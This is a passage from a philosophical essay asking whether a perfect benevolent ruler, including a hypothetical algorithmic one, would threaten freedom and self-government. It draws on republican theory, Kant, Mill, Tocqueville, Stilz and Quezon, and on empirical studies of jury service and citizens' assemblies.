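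Goldwater denies that a slave can be free from actual interference, because a prisoner who sits still is no freer than one who pushes at the walls, and a law against painting a house white restricts its owner before anyone enforces it. The prison comparison works well for a slave, who would be stopped if he walked away. It works less well for Marta, because this ruler would not stop her if she opened the bakery.

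Some republicans give probability a larger role than Pettit does. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, describes unfreedom as subjection to a risk of arbitrary interference. If that risk is zero, this version of the theory seems unable to condemn a perfect ruler.

### Simpson's three masters

Simpson argues that nobody could ever have the freedom republicans want. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, but none of whom could do it alone. If one master is ready to attack and the other two are kind enough to refuse, the slave is plainly at the mercy of those two. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated when all three are kind, because he depends on their joint goodwill and would be wise to stay in their favor.

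The same is true of anyone who lives among other people. Simpson describes a Dalit, a member of the group once called "Untouchable", drawing water from the communal well in a village where people used to lynch Dalits for doing so. Everyone in the village now rejects caste. He is safe only because the villagers changed their minds, which republicans do not count as protection.

Republicans cannot simply deny that uncoordinated people have power, because they rely on the people to control the state, which no citizen could resist alone. If citizens' ability to combine gives them power over the state, it also seems to give them power over any individual. If it does not, nothing checks the state. Either the people or the state therefore dominates everyone, and Simpson concludes that freedom has to rest partly on civic virtue.

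This point helps the case for a perfect ruler more than Simpson needed it to. If people must always rely on someone's goodwill, relying on a ruler's is not a special defect of this kind of rule. The residents could reasonably ask whose goodwill is more dependable, and the perfect ruler's is more dependable by definition.

Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might combine do not yet have the power to act together. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening and any two of her neighbours could overpower her. To attack her together, two of them would have to want to, know this about each other, and share a plan. Until they have the shared knowledge and the plan, they might become a threat but do not have power over her. By contrast, when a black customer entered a café full of hostile whites in the American South in the early twentieth century, everyone there knew that if one white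 person told the customer to leave, the others would join in. The whites therefore dominated the customer even if nobody spoke.

In a healthy democracy, they argue, citizens know that others will support them against a government that abuses the constitution, but don't expect the same support for attacking a neighbour. Pettit compares citizens to drivers, who together follow the rules of the road and so avoid collisions, but have no similar plan for attacking cyclists.

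This is a good answer to the claim that everyone dominates everyone, but it makes freedom depend on fine distinctions. Lovett and Pettit concede that Simpson's slave may have good reason to fear masters who do not yet dominate him but could easily form a plan. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, concludes that republican freedom might be possible, but that its protection requirement is too vague to settle the question.

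### Kolodny's test

Kolodny's essay *Being Under the Power of Others* includes a test for domination, which Simpson calls the Can Do test. Simpson says that Kolodny suggested it on the republicans' behalf without endorsing it. Under the test, one person dominates another if the first would succeed in interfering with the second if they decided to, while everyone else's intentions stayed the same. A perfect ruler with power over careers therefore counts as dominating others. None of Simpson's three kindly masters does, since none could succeed alone. But the same is true of each citizen in relation to the state, which is why Simpson thinks the test overlooks powers that people have only together.

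Kolodny's larger complaint is that republicans worry about the mere possibility that a powerful person might behave badly, when what matters is how people actually stand in relation to each other. In his 2025 replies to critics, he calls the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of two other concerns, one about protection from invasion and one about social hierarchy. If he is right, very little remains of the objection to a perfect machine, because it will not invade anyone's rights and, on his theory, a machine cannot be anyone's superior.

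Pettit replies that power over someone is a fact about the actual world. The possible arrival of a tyrant is a reason for concern only if it is likely, but someone already present who can interfere at will has power over others now. Pettit also uses Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife Nora. If inferiority were the only problem, he argues, Torvald's complete goodwill would solve it, and the case for changing the law would be much weaker.

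Kolodny could answer that Torvald's legal position still ranks him above Nora in the eyes of others. Even so, Pettit's theory covers a kind of domination that Kolodny's does not. For Pettit, any agent can dominate, including a corporation or a state, and an agent is a system that reliably pursues goals across changing circumstances, guided by its representation of them. The algocrat fits that description, so it might be the master of all the residents even if it left them equal to one another.

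### A ruler the people can dismiss

Pettit identifies three ways a state could dominate its citizens, and gives a remedy for each. It could keep them from leaving, so the constitution should protect their right to go. It could treat some of them worse than others, so it needs general, public laws and independent courts. And it could impose whatever general laws it liked, so the people need to be able to choose and replace those in government, and to challenge them in the courts, the media and the streets.

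The system should also pass what Pettit calls the "tough-luck test". If the state builds a prison near someone's home, that person should have good reason to think the cause was bad luck, not the authorities' hostility. A perfect ruler would pass easily, since it is hostile to nobody. But Pettit applies the test to systems that people already control together on roughly equal terms, and people do not control an unchecked ruler.

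An acceptable ruler would therefore have to give reasons, face challenges that can succeed, and leave when the people dismiss it, even without proof of wrongdoing. Republicans want this power even if the ruler never betrays anyone, because residents who can dismiss the ruler have set the terms on which it interferes with them. Andrea has done the same with Bob if she can get her keys back from him on a day's notice.

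A perfect ruler would resign if that were best for the town, so dismissing it against its advice would always be a mistake, judged by results. Republicans have to accept that the town's freedom consists partly in being able to make that mistake.

A formal right to remove the ruler isn't enough. Lovett and Pettit say that people may be unable to check a government if it intimidates them, or if they have become too indifferent to support anyone who protests. A perfect ruler would not intimidate anyone, but decades of excellent budgets could easily make the residents indifferent. The ruler must also be unable to block its own dismissal. If it could stay in office but chooses to leave, the residents can dismiss it only with its permission, so they still have a kindly master. The same problem arises for any plan to hand decisions to AI that assumes people can take them back.

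The power to remove the ruler also protects the residents as a group better than it protects any one of them. Marta has one vote in 10,000, and Simpson points out that an equal say in a gang's decisions does not protect a member whom the rest decide to attack. Marta needs some choices, including her career, that neither the ruler nor the majority can take from her.

A ruler that met all these requirements would still govern in the everyday sense. It would set the taxes, and Marta would have to pay them even in a year when she thought the town should have had its pool. But it would hold its power on the residents' terms, as an elected mayor does, so it would be their agent. Republicans can accept a perfect ruler in that position, but not one the town can't dismiss, even if it would govern in exactly the same way.

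## The value of making a decision oneself

Suppose the town can dismiss its perfect ruler at any time, so republicans have no objection. The ruler still makes every decision, always correctly. Something may still be missing, because the people who live with these decisions don't make them. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* contrasts autonomy, or rule by the self, with orthonomy, or rule by what is right. Under a perfect ruler, Marta's life could have plenty of orthonomy and no autonomy. Many philosophers think that authorship, the fact that a decision is one's own, can make a worse decision preferable to a better one made by someone else.

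### Kant, Mill and Waldron

Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), describes a government that treats its subjects as a kind father treats his children. They wait for the head of state to judge how they ought to be happy. Kant calls this the greatest despotism conceivable, however benevolent the ruler, because it leaves the subjects with no rights at all. He argues that nobody may compel others to be happy in a particular way, and that each person may pursue happiness in their own way as long as they leave others the same freedom. He adds that people disagree too much about happiness for any law to rest on it. His objection to compulsion doesn't depend on the ruler's ignorance, so it applies even to a perfect ruler who knows what makes each subject happy.

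Kant's principle protects Marta's career better than it protects the town's vote. His test of a just law is whether a whole people could possibly agree to it, and a law can pass even if the people would refuse it if asked. In his example, subjects who think a war unnecessary must still pay a war tax, because the war might be necessary, though they may protest if the tax exempts some landowners and burdens others. A perfect ruler's tax code would pass this test easily. Kant says that law must come from the united will of the people, but he denies the vote to women, servants and labourers. Robert Taylor argues that Kant always supported enlightened absolutism, as a stage on the way to self-government, which the monarch himself would introduce.

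In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that a person who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no faculty except imitation. Mill grants that such a person might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asks, "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" He then imagines automatons in human form that build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace even the stunted people of his own day with them.

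Mill mostly argues that people grow by making their own decisions, since judgment and self-control weaken without use. That argument gives no reason to leave Marta a decision from which she would learn nothing. But Mill also says that a person has a character only if his desires and impulses are his own. This is closer to a claim about being the author of one's own life, because a life that someone else has planned may show very little of the person living it.

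Jeremy Waldron's article "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981) argues that people can have a right to do something morally wrong. *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of Pomona College class notes on the article, resolves the apparent contradiction by distinguishing two kinds of right. Having a liberty to do something means having no duty not to do it, while having a claim-right to do it means that other people have a duty not to stop you. In one of Waldron's examples, a lottery winner spends everything on racehorses and champagne and gives nothing to a desperate charity. The winner may be acting wrongly, but everyone else may still have a duty not to interfere. Waldron argues that rights exist to protect choices in the important parts of a person's life, and that they would protect little of importance if they covered only morally indifferent options.

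Marta needs less than this. If she takes over the bakery she makes a mistake about what suits her, but she doesn't wrong anybody.

### A career, an operation and a tax code

These arguments support three different claims. The first is that any decision has more value when people make it themselves. The second is that some goods exist only if people choose them. The third is that people have a right to decide even when their deciding adds no value.

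T. M. Scanlon, in *The Significance of Choice*, gives several reasons for wanting outcomes to depend on one's own choices. Diners usually know their own tastes, so they do better by ordering for themselves. A perfect ruler would order even better for them, so this reason would no longer apply. But a husband wants an anniversary present to express his own feelings, and a better one picked by a shop assistant would not do that. Losing a choice that adults normally make can also be humiliating, because it suggests that one isn't competent to make it. A ruler that chose for everybody would weaken this last reason, since it would single nobody out.

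Marta's choice of career is a good example of a decision that has added value when she makes it herself, because her career will fill most of her days and reflects what she cares about. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl argue that people want to shape their own lives as well as have good things in them.

An operation is a mixed case. Suppose surgery would probably lengthen Marta's life but might cause her to lose the use of a hand. Whether to accept that risk depends on what she wants to do with her life, and the choice may be worth more to her if she makes it herself. But she would gain nothing by choosing where the surgeon should cut. Similarly, a resident who wrote the whole tax code alone would be more fully its author than any voter is, but hardly anyone would think that made the code better.

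So authorship adds value only to some decisions, and it adds most to those that express what a person cares about. Even then, its value may depend on what the person decides. Lovett and Zuehl are open to the idea that a morally bad life is worse for being self-authored. Sarah Conly argues that people are so often irrational that their choices defeat their own goals, and that government could often serve those goals better by stopping them. If Marta most wants to be useful to sick people, choosing the bakery makes her the author of a life she has reason to regret. None of these writers says how large a mistake the value of authorship can outweigh.

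The claim that some goods exist only if people choose them is more modest and easier to defend. A perfect matchmaker could find Marta the best possible husband, but could not produce a marriage of two willing people without asking them. Locke similarly argued that force cannot create faith, because faith consists in inward conviction. In these cases a perfect ruler would leave the choice to the people concerned, because the good depends on their making it. These goods therefore limit what a perfect ruler would decide, but they are not an objection to its deciding everything else.

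How far the limit reaches depends on how much choice each good requires. Couples can freely agree to a match their parents found. A woman assigned to nursing might come to see it as her calling, and if that is enough, the ruler could assign Marta to the hospital and wait for her to accept it. Lovett and Zuehl deny that approving of one's life is enough to make one its author, because one's own choices must also have helped to cause it. That seems right about authorship, but it doesn't show that a vocation requires authorship from the start. An appendix operation doesn't require it, since it works just as well on an unconscious patient. A tax code also raises the same revenue whoever wrote it, but residents who voted to tax themselves for a poorer neighbourhood's pool would be acting generously, which they would not be if the ruler imposed the tax.

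Surgery provides the strongest case for a right to decide. A competent adult may refuse an operation that would save her life, and doctors generally have to accept her refusal. Making the decision herself may add nothing to her life and may end it, so her right to decide cannot depend on how much value deciding adds each time. A right to choose a career is plausible for the same reason.

*Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) argues that autonomy does not require a right to act wrongly, because people can shape themselves by choosing among permissible options that differ enough, such as becoming a nurse or a baker. On this account, the intuition that people have a right to do wrong comes from caution, since interfering wrongly is a more serious risk than holding back. A perfect ruler would never interfere wrongly, so it would not need this caution.

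One reply, given in the Pomona notes, is that making the right choice loses some of its value if the wrong choice was impossible. Suppose the ruler lets Marta choose and she picks nursing, but it would have stopped her if she had picked the bakery. Lovett and Zuehl discuss a political version, in which a country elects a right-wing party, but a foreign power would have installed that party by a coup if the Communists had won. They think this impairs the voters' authorship, even though the voters got what they voted for. Marta's choice is impaired in the same way, so a ruler that wants her to be the author of her career has to be willing to let her choose wrongly.

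No individual has a comparable right over the tax code, because it also binds everybody else. If there is a right to adopt a bad tax code, it must belong to the residents jointly.

### Whether voters are the authors of the law

Lovett and Zuehl imagine that a reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in the current state of society and produces perfectly just laws. They accept that an unjust society would have weighty reasons to replace its legislature with the algorithm, but they think it would lose something important, because its citizens would no longer be joint authors of their laws. The loss can't be one of equality, because everyone would be equally powerless, as under Lechterman's algocrat. They also doubt that it is a loss of freedom from coercion, since an algorithm is not an agent and so cannot coerce anyone.

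One objection is that residents do not make decisions themselves even now. Marta's vote will almost never change a result, least of all in a national election with millions of voters. Kolodny denies that democracy is a form of autonomy, partly because a voter has a say in the outcome but does not control it. Outvoted residents have not governed themselves either. Robert Paul Wolff, in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), concludes that in principle only unanimous direct democracy leaves every citizen autonomous.

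Lovett and Zuehl reply that people can be authors together without any of them being in control. A jazz quartet can be the joint author of a performance, though no player controls what the other three do. They define a joint intention by three conditions, which the bridge can illustrate:

1. Each person in the group aims at the group's repairing the bridge.
2. Each plans to do a part, such as voting for the repair, and the plans are compatible.
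3. Most of them will do their part only if they expect enough of the others to do theirs for it to help.

If the joint intention then brings about the repair in the normal way, everyone who shared it is a joint author of the repair. A vote can help cause the result without being decisive. Lovett and Zuehl also deny that a person's authorship shrinks as their share of the influence does. They think authorship depends on how much the joint intention contributed, and an intention that 6,000 residents share may contribute a great deal.

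If authorship doesn't depend on individual influence, this reply seems to imply, implausibly, that Marta would lose nothing if the whole town voted on her career. Lovett and Zuehl answer that she would often be outvoted and so would not be an author of the result. Even when she won, her authorship would depend on enough neighbours happening to agree with her, so it would be less secure than if she decided alone. This answer explains why she should choose her own career, but in giving it they concede that individual control, which voters lack, is worth having.

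Defenders of self-government concede that people who lose a vote have less of it than people who win, and that permanent minorities have rather little. People who lose only some votes keep some self-government, because much of the law they live under dates from years when their side won. They may also share the broad aims behind a policy they voted against. British voters can disagree over whether the National Health Service should get £190 billion or £200 billion and still be joint authors of its existence. If Marta loses a town vote on a pool, she may still be a joint author of the town's practice of deciding such things by voting.

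The account shows that joint authorship is possible in a large society, but not that it is common. Lovett and Zuehl's main example is Social Security, the American pension system, and they ask readers to imagine that Democratic voters in 1932 shared a plan to create it. Lovett (2020) argues that if voters are as ignorant and irrational as many political scientists believe, democracy gives them little of this kind of autonomy. Residents who choose the pool because of a misleading leaflet have little authorship of the decision. If most votes are like that, the value of authorship does little to offset the 18 extra mistakes a year.

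### Makers and takers

In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, Anna Stilz (2015) approaches collective authorship by asking why colonial rule was wrong. Someone who judges governments only by their results can condemn King Leopold's Congo, where officials took families hostage to make men collect rubber, but would have no complaint against a colonial power that protected its subjects' basic rights. Stilz thinks most people would still object to such a power. She describes citizens as both "takers", who benefit from good institutions, and "makers", who have an interest in creating those institutions together.

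Giving the subjects a vote does not fully answer the objection. Stilz imagines that France had overthrown Libya's dictator in 2011, annexed the country, governed it justly and given every Libyan the same rights as a French citizen. She thinks the annexation would still be wrong. Ireland elected members to the British Parliament from 1801, and France gave Algerian adults the vote in the 1950s, but both peoples still had a strong claim to independence.

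In Stilz's own theory, a state is something its citizens do together by paying taxes, obeying the law and cooperating with officials, each expecting the others to do the same. The state is their own creation if it protects basic rights and a wide majority willingly affirm their part in it. This gives her a different answer to the problem of the losing side. She often disagrees with her university colleagues about whom to hire, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled their decision, even to appoint the candidate she had wanted. Marta might feel the same about a ruler that cancelled the town's vote and gave her the pool.

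Not everyone feels this way. Albert Einstein reportedly compared his allegiance to the state to his relationship with a life insurance company. Someone with that attitude loses nothing if an equally just foreign power takes over, and Stilz admits that if most people were like Einstein, objections to a reformed empire would be much weaker.

### Quezon's preference

Manuel Quezon, president of the Philippines while it was still under American sovereignty, gave the best-known statement of the opposite attitude. He said he would prefer a government "run like hell by Filipinos" to one "run like heaven by Americans". Similar sayings are attributed to Gandhi and Kwame Nkrumah, but Quezon's is especially useful because he explained what he meant.

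In *Speech of President Quezon on Civil Liberties, December 9, 1939*, Quezon (1939) repeated his remark that he preferred bad government by Filipinos to good government by Americans. He was speaking at a student speaking contest in Manila, after one speaker had warned that independence might cost Filipinos their liberties. He extended the remark to any foreign government and promised to go on saying it as long as he lived. Taken alone, this is about as strong a preference for self-government over good government as anyone could express.

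But he immediately denied that the choice was real. A Filipino government would not be hell, he said, and no foreign government could ever be heaven. He mentioned concentration camps in the early years of American rule and a law that imprisoned tenant farmers for leaving a landlord they owed money. He also said he had first made the remark because an American governor-general, Leonard Wood, was trying to undo what a predecessor had done to let Filipinos govern.

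*That most famous phrase* (Manuel L. Quezon III, 2025) gives a longer version of the remark, in which President Quezon adds, "because no matter how bad, a Filipino government might be improved". This is an argument from results over time, since people can correct a bad government of their own but perhaps not a foreign one. It gives no reason to reject a perfect ruler, which needs no improvement.

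*The Political philosophy of Manuel L. Quezon* describes him less charitably, as pro-American when the administration in Washington favoured his party and anti-American when it did not. His remark may still be right, but this is a reason not to treat it as a considered judgment about the value of making one's own laws. The remark is also about the ruler's nationality. In the same speech Quezon asked whether his listeners would trust a foreigner more than a man of their "own flesh and blood", and he called it almost treason to think Filipinos would be freer under Americans. A Filipino dictator would satisfy his preference as worded, even if no other Filipino had any part in making the laws.

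The remark was therefore persuasive in large part because people doubted that foreign rule was good or would stay good. Colonial subjects were never offered a perfect ruler, so their rejection of actual empires is weak evidence that they would have rejected such a ruler.

Ireland and Algeria are somewhat better evidence, because the demand for independence continued after reforms and the right to vote were granted. But both had a history of conquest, and Stilz compares such peoples to a wife who may reasonably want to leave a reformed alcoholic even though he now treats her well. Where the relationship improves enough, the wish to leave may fade. Americans overthrew Hawaii's monarchy in 1893, but Stilz reports that after discrimination had eased, 93% of voters supported becoming a US state. Scotland and Quebec are the closest cases to the thought experiment, because they have large separatist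 movements without a comparable legacy of oppression. Stilz thinks they have a real but weaker claim to more self-government. Even there, separatists expect to get policies they prefer, so their wish to decide is mixed with a wish for different results.

Stilz also limits the claim, because she thinks foreign rule can continue for a time, ideally under an impartial international body, if the colonial power's departure would lead one part of the population to oppress another. Michael Walzer, in *The Moral Standing of States*, gives self-determination more weight. By Stilz's account, he wants outsiders to presume that a community and its government fit each other even when the government is oppressive, unless it resorts to massacre, enslavement or mass expulsion. Stilz replies that people's support for a government counts only if they were free to withhold it.

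### Choosing a ruler for good

Suppose that all the residents, fully informed and under no pressure, vote to let the perfect ruler decide everything. Their vote is self-authored, but the ruler's later decisions may not be. Lovett and Zuehl consider a small society governed by elders whom the people could easily remove. The people jointly author the elders' rule, but they don't author the elders' policies unless they also determine them. By the same reasoning, the residents would have authored the decision to have a ruler, but not the ruler's decision to repair the bridge.

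Stilz's theory is more favourable to the ruler. It doesn't require full democracy, as long as people are free to form and express dissenting opinions and a wide majority actually affirm their institutions. A perfect ruler that allowed free speech and kept the residents' willing support could meet both conditions. Whether the residents governed themselves would then depend on their continued support for the ruler, not on who wrote the budget.

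Wolff thinks people can choose to give up their autonomy, and that this is sometimes reasonable. A patient who accepts whatever treatment the doctor prescribes has given it up on questions of health. Wolff even wonders whether, in a world of technical experts, keeping it is ever reasonable. But he insists that people who promise to obey give up their autonomy, and are not exercising it when they later keep the promise. An autonomous person may do what someone else commands, but never because of the command. He applies this to democracy too, and describes a promise to obey the majority as a kind of voluntary slavery. If he is right, an outvoted resident is no more autonomous than a subject of the perfect ruler, and the ruler at least makes better decisions. Wolff is defending anarchism, and his argument gives little support to the town's right to vote.

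The extreme case is selling oneself into slavery. Mill argues in the last chapter of *On Liberty* that we respect a person's voluntary choices for the sake of his liberty, and someone who sells himself gives up all future use of it in one act. The principle of freedom therefore cannot require that he should be "free not to be free". Kant gives a weaker argument, that nobody can make a contract to have only duties and no rights because it would remove the right to make contracts and so cancel itself. But an official who resigns uses a power of the office to end that power, and the resignation is still valid.

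Many irrevocable choices are unobjectionable. If Marta has a child or agrees to an amputation, she can't reverse it, but she goes on making the other decisions in her life. Mill accepts that life constantly requires people to consent to particular limits on their freedom. His argument applies when a choice is both permanent and general, so that no later decision will be the person's own. If Marta hands all her future choices to the ruler at nineteen, the trouble is that nothing she thinks or wants at fifty will have any authority over her own life, even though the ruler will know what she wants better than she does.

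Permanence matters even more for a town, because its population changes. If the residents vote every December on whether to keep the ruler, and could really vote no, each year's adults decide again to live under it. If they install it permanently, then sixty years later nearly everyone who voted for it will be dead, and the people living under it will have chosen neither the ruler nor its decisions. Lovett and Zuehl compare their algorithm to government by the "dead hand of the past", an old complaint about constitutions that later generations cannot change.

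## Mill's argument against the good despot

The town's adults can change their minds about the perfect ruler in a vote every December, but after sixty years of the ruler making every other decision, they may have become a different sort of people. Mill bases his case against a good despot on this effect in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). In the third chapter he attacks what he says is a common opinion, that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed.

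### What Mill grants the despot

Mill first grants everything the despot's admirers promise: good laws, just courts, light and fairly shared taxes, and the best people in every position of trust. He then points out that the despot would have to know in detail how every branch of government works in every district, with the same twenty-four hours in his day as a labourer. Otherwise he would have to choose many honest officials who can work under supervision, and the few people fit to supervise them. He would need to be "not merely a good monarch, but an all-seeing one". Mill doubts that anyone capable of the job would agree to do it, except to rescue a country from intolerable evils and prepare it for something better.

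This difficulty might be enough of an argument against real monarchs, but Mill says he doesn't need to rely on it. He supposes it has been overcome and asks what sort of human beings would live under such a ruler. He intends his objection to apply however well the ruler governs.

### Thought, feeling and action

The argument has four steps:

1. Under absolute power, the people have no say in their common affairs. At most they may make suggestions, and the ruler will probably hear only those of people who already have a reputation for ability.
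2. Very few people will think hard about a subject when their thoughts can have no practical effect, so most people stop thinking about public business.
3. People come to care about the things they act for. Someone who has nothing to do for his country will not care about it.
4. The public therefore loses both its understanding of common affairs and its interest in them, and turns to making money and to private amusements.

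Mill expects people under a good despot to keep some of their intelligence. They would still have to earn a living, some would study science, and the government would train its own officials. But the public would understand politics only as well as someone who has never picked up a saw understands carpentry.

Later in the chapter, Mill adds that people give up more readily when they are sure their efforts are useless than when someone discourages them. This makes a perfect ruler worse than an ordinary good king. A clever subject may notice something the king has missed, but no resident of the town could improve on the perfect ruler's budget, so nobody has a practical reason to read it.

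Mill argued that public duties educate the people who perform them. He thought that sitting in the popular courts and the assembly had made the average Athenian intellectually superior to the average citizen of any other society, ancient or modern, and that jury service and parish offices did the same, to a lesser degree, for the English lower middle class. A juror has to weigh interests that are not his own and follow a rule rather than his own preference, usually alongside people with more practice at it. Without this "school of public spirit", Mill says, neighbours see each other only as rivals. He concludes that any participation is useful, even in the smallest public function.

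The second and third steps are plausible but too strong. Football supporters study tactics closely though they have no power over the team, and colonial subjects with little say in their government, such as Filipinos in Quezon's time, have cared a great deal about their countries. Some of Mill's evidence is also worthless. He tries to show that passive people are envious by ranking nations by envy, with "Orientals" first and southern Europeans next.

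Even so, the chapter corrects the common reading that Mill's view allows for a despot who leaves his subjects alone. Those subjects would still have nothing to do in public affairs, so such a despot doesn't satisfy Mill's view as a whole. Berlin's claim, quoted in Ayshford (2022), that a despot who leaves his subjects a wide area of liberty "meets with Mill's specification" may be true of the principle in *On Liberty*, which limits how far anyone may interfere with a person but doesn't settle who should govern.

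### A despot who allows public opinion

Mill next imagines a despot who sees the danger and restrains himself. He allows a free press, lets towns manage their own business and consults an elected council, but keeps the final power to tax and make laws. Mill accepts that this would remove a considerable part of the harm. But people who can form their own opinions will sometimes disagree with the government, and eventually the majority may oppose the despot. If he gives way, he is no longer a despot but a constitutional king whom nobody can remove. If he refuses, he must either suppress the opposition, which makes the people passive again, or live in permanent conflict with them until he gives way or is replaced by someone who will.

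Suppose the perfect ruler lets the town elect a council, and the council votes to build a pool when the ruler would rather repair a bridge. If the ruler builds the pool, the residents have made the decision, but if it repairs the bridge anyway, the council learns that its votes count only when they agree with the ruler.

The ruler could try to escape the dilemma by explaining its good reasons for repairing the bridge. That would make conflicts rarer, though residents who care more about swimming might not change their minds. The ruler could also leave the pool to the council and keep control of the bridge. Mill could correctly answer that it would then no longer be a despot about the pool and that the residents would still be passive about the bridge, but this doesn't show that the division is bad. Democracies already decide some matters by vote and leave others to judges. The dilemma shows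 that a ruler can make people capable in public affairs only by giving up some control over those affairs, but a wise ruler might still be able to decide how much to give up.

### Why a good despotism may be worse than a bad one

Mill thinks a good despotism does more harm than a bad one in any country that is at all advanced, because it is "far more relaxing and enervating" to people's thoughts, feelings and energies. In Rome, he says, nearly two generations of mild rule under Augustus left the people without the spirit to rebel against Augustus's much harsher successor, Tiberius.

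Mill also thinks good despots meddle more than bad ones. A bad despot who has satisfied his own appetites may leave people alone, but a good one insists on teaching them to run their own business better. His example is Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, whose regulations tied the main French manufactures to fixed processes.

Neither reason is a strong argument against a perfect ruler. On Mill's account, the loss of spirit under Augustus became disastrous because Tiberius came next, and a perfect ruler that stays in power has no successor. Colbert regulated manufacturers more than was good for them, which a perfect ruler would not do. But the example of Rome is a serious warning about a ruler that is rarely wrong, or that might be replaced, because the better it governs, the less able the residents will be to manage without it.

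Mill makes one exception for advanced countries. A free people in an extreme emergency may choose to give someone absolute power for a limited time. This is excusable only if the dictator uses all of that power to remove the obstacles to the nation's freedom, as Mill thought Solon and Pittacus had done in ancient Greece.

### Tocqueville's guardians

The French writer Tocqueville described a similar danger in *Democracy in America* in 1840. He expected the rulers of democratic nations to become guardians rather than tyrants. He imagined "an immense and tutelary power" over a crowd of equal and isolated people, each busy with small pleasures. This power looks after their security, makes their pleasures easy and manages their main concerns. It resembles a parent, except that it tries to keep people children forever instead of preparing them for adulthood. It seldom forces them to do anything,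 but it surrounds them with small, complicated rules, and they gradually lose the habit of using their own will.

Mill worried most about national affairs, while Tocqueville worried more about small matters. Tocqueville was inclined to think people need freedom more in little things than in great ones, if they could be sure of having one without the other. Having to obey on important matters affects people only occasionally, but control over minor ones thwarts them every day until they stop trying. Mill would therefore be more troubled by a ruler that wrote the town's budget but left Marta to run the bakery, and Tocqueville by one that left the budget to the council but set her recipes and opening hours.

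Tocqueville also denied that elections solve the problem. He wrote that citizens "shake off their state of dependence just long enough to select their master" and then return to it. He still thought an elected guardian far better than one who answers to nobody, but he could not see how people who had given up the habit of governing themselves would choose their governors well.

This is a problem for any scheme that relies on the power to dismiss a ruler. The town's residents might keep their December vote for sixty years but lose the ability to tell when to use it. That loss wouldn't harm the budget under a perfect ruler, because dismissing it would always be a mistake, but it would leave the residents without a working safeguard against a ruler that makes two mistakes a year.

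Tocqueville's remedies included elected local officers, associations of private citizens, a free press and strong courts. The first two give people public business to do. His prediction has not obviously come true. Governments regulate far more of daily life than they did in 1840, yet citizens still protest, form associations and vote governments out.

### Despotism as a school

Mill did not think despotism was always bad for character. In *On Liberty*, he calls it a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aims to improve them and succeeds. Until people can improve through free and equal discussion, he says, they can only obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if they are lucky enough to find one. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill applies this to colonies. He argues that a good native despot is a rare accident, but that a more civilised country should be able to supply good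 government continuously, and he calls rulers who don't try "selfish usurpers". Mill was not neutral on this, since he worked for the East India Company for most of his adult life.

Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011), argue that this was a developed theory and not just an excuse for empire. They put it together from several of his books. The despot's subjects acquire the virtues of citizens in stages:

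1. They learn obedience and steady work.
2. The despot replaces personal commands with general laws. Mill is vague about how this would give people more to decide, so Chiu and Taylor borrow a system he praised elsewhere, in which peasants hold secure land at a fixed rent. They keep whatever they produce beyond it, and so learn to plan, save and control themselves.
3. They learn to resist tyranny by siding with the despot against local lords, and they come to feel that they belong to a nation, not just a village.
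4. Their representatives advise the despot, until the custom of consulting them grows into government by consent.

By the end, the people can govern themselves and the despotism has made itself unnecessary.

Chiu and Taylor think Mill's theory is coherent but has a large gap, because it doesn't adequately explain why any despot would educate and empower his people. Mill hints that rivalry with other powers might push a king to do so. Kant had a fuller version of this explanation, in which monarchs who compete with other states have to educate and empower their people to pay for wars. For colonies, Mill relied on the conscience and training of English officials. Chiu and Taylor find this surprising in a writer who said elsewhere that men in general are unfit for power, even over their own wives.

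Good intentions were also not enough to ensure good rule. In Bengal, British officials wanted to give farmers secure tenure, but they mistook hereditary rent collectors for English-style landowners and gave them the land. According to Mill, the new landlords did nothing to improve their estates.

The Fraser Institute's *Mill's Considerations on Representative Government* raises another objection, that Mill paid too little attention to who would judge whether a people was ready for self-government. It lists his conditions for readiness: the people must be willing to accept self-government, willing to do what keeps it going, and willing and able to do what it requires of them. Rulers who profit from an empire may not want to leave, which would give them a reason to keep judging the people unready.

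A perfect ruler has no such motive and would not misjudge whether the residents are ready to govern themselves, but it still needs a standard for readiness. If they must be able to decide as well as the ruler, they will never be ready. Mill's much lower standard requires only that people be able to improve through conviction or persuasion, and he thought that every nation he was concerned with had reached this point long ago. By that standard the town's adults are ready now, and a ruler that agreed with Mill would hand over power on its first day.

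### Juries and citizens' assemblies

Mill's claim that participation improves people is one about cause and effect. Researchers have tested smaller versions of it.

The largest of these tests examined jury service, one of Mill's own examples. Gastil, Deess and colleagues (2008), in *Jury Service and Electoral Participation*, collected the records of 13,237 jurors in eight American counties and found voting histories for 8,614 of them. They compared jurors who had deliberated with jurors whose trials had ended early, for instance through a mistrial or a settlement. Since jurors don't control whether a trial ends early, the comparison is close to an experiment.

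Among people who had previously voted in fewer than half of elections, serving on a criminal jury raised later turnout by about 4 percentage points if the jury reached a verdict and by about 7 if it deadlocked on at least one charge. Deadlocked juries had argued for nine hours on average, compared with less than four for the others. The researchers found no significant effect on frequent voters, or on anyone who had served on a civil jury.

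Alternates hear the whole case but take no part in deciding it. Gastil and colleagues found no significant effect on their turnout, and concluded that deliberating is what matters. Mill would have expected this, but the evidence is thin. The estimate for alternates who had rarely voted was about 2 points, with a standard error of 4, so the true effect could easily be as large as it was for jurors who reached a verdict. Turnout is also a limited measure, because someone may vote more often without judging any better.

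Attitudes are closer to what Mill meant by public spirit. Gastil, Black and colleagues (2008), in *From group member to democratic citizen*, conclude that deliberating with fellow jurors strengthens jurors' confidence in other citizens and in public institutions. But most of the civic attitudes they measured also predicted how jurors experienced the deliberation, so the influence ran in both directions.

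Citizens' assemblies bring together ordinary people, often chosen by lottery, to discuss a public question. The results are mixed:

- In Germany, *The Impact of Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Resilience* compared 435 randomly selected people who met their members of parliament in assemblies with 2,748 randomly selected people from the same six districts. Participants gained substantially in political trust, in political participation and in efficacy, the sense that they can understand and influence politics.
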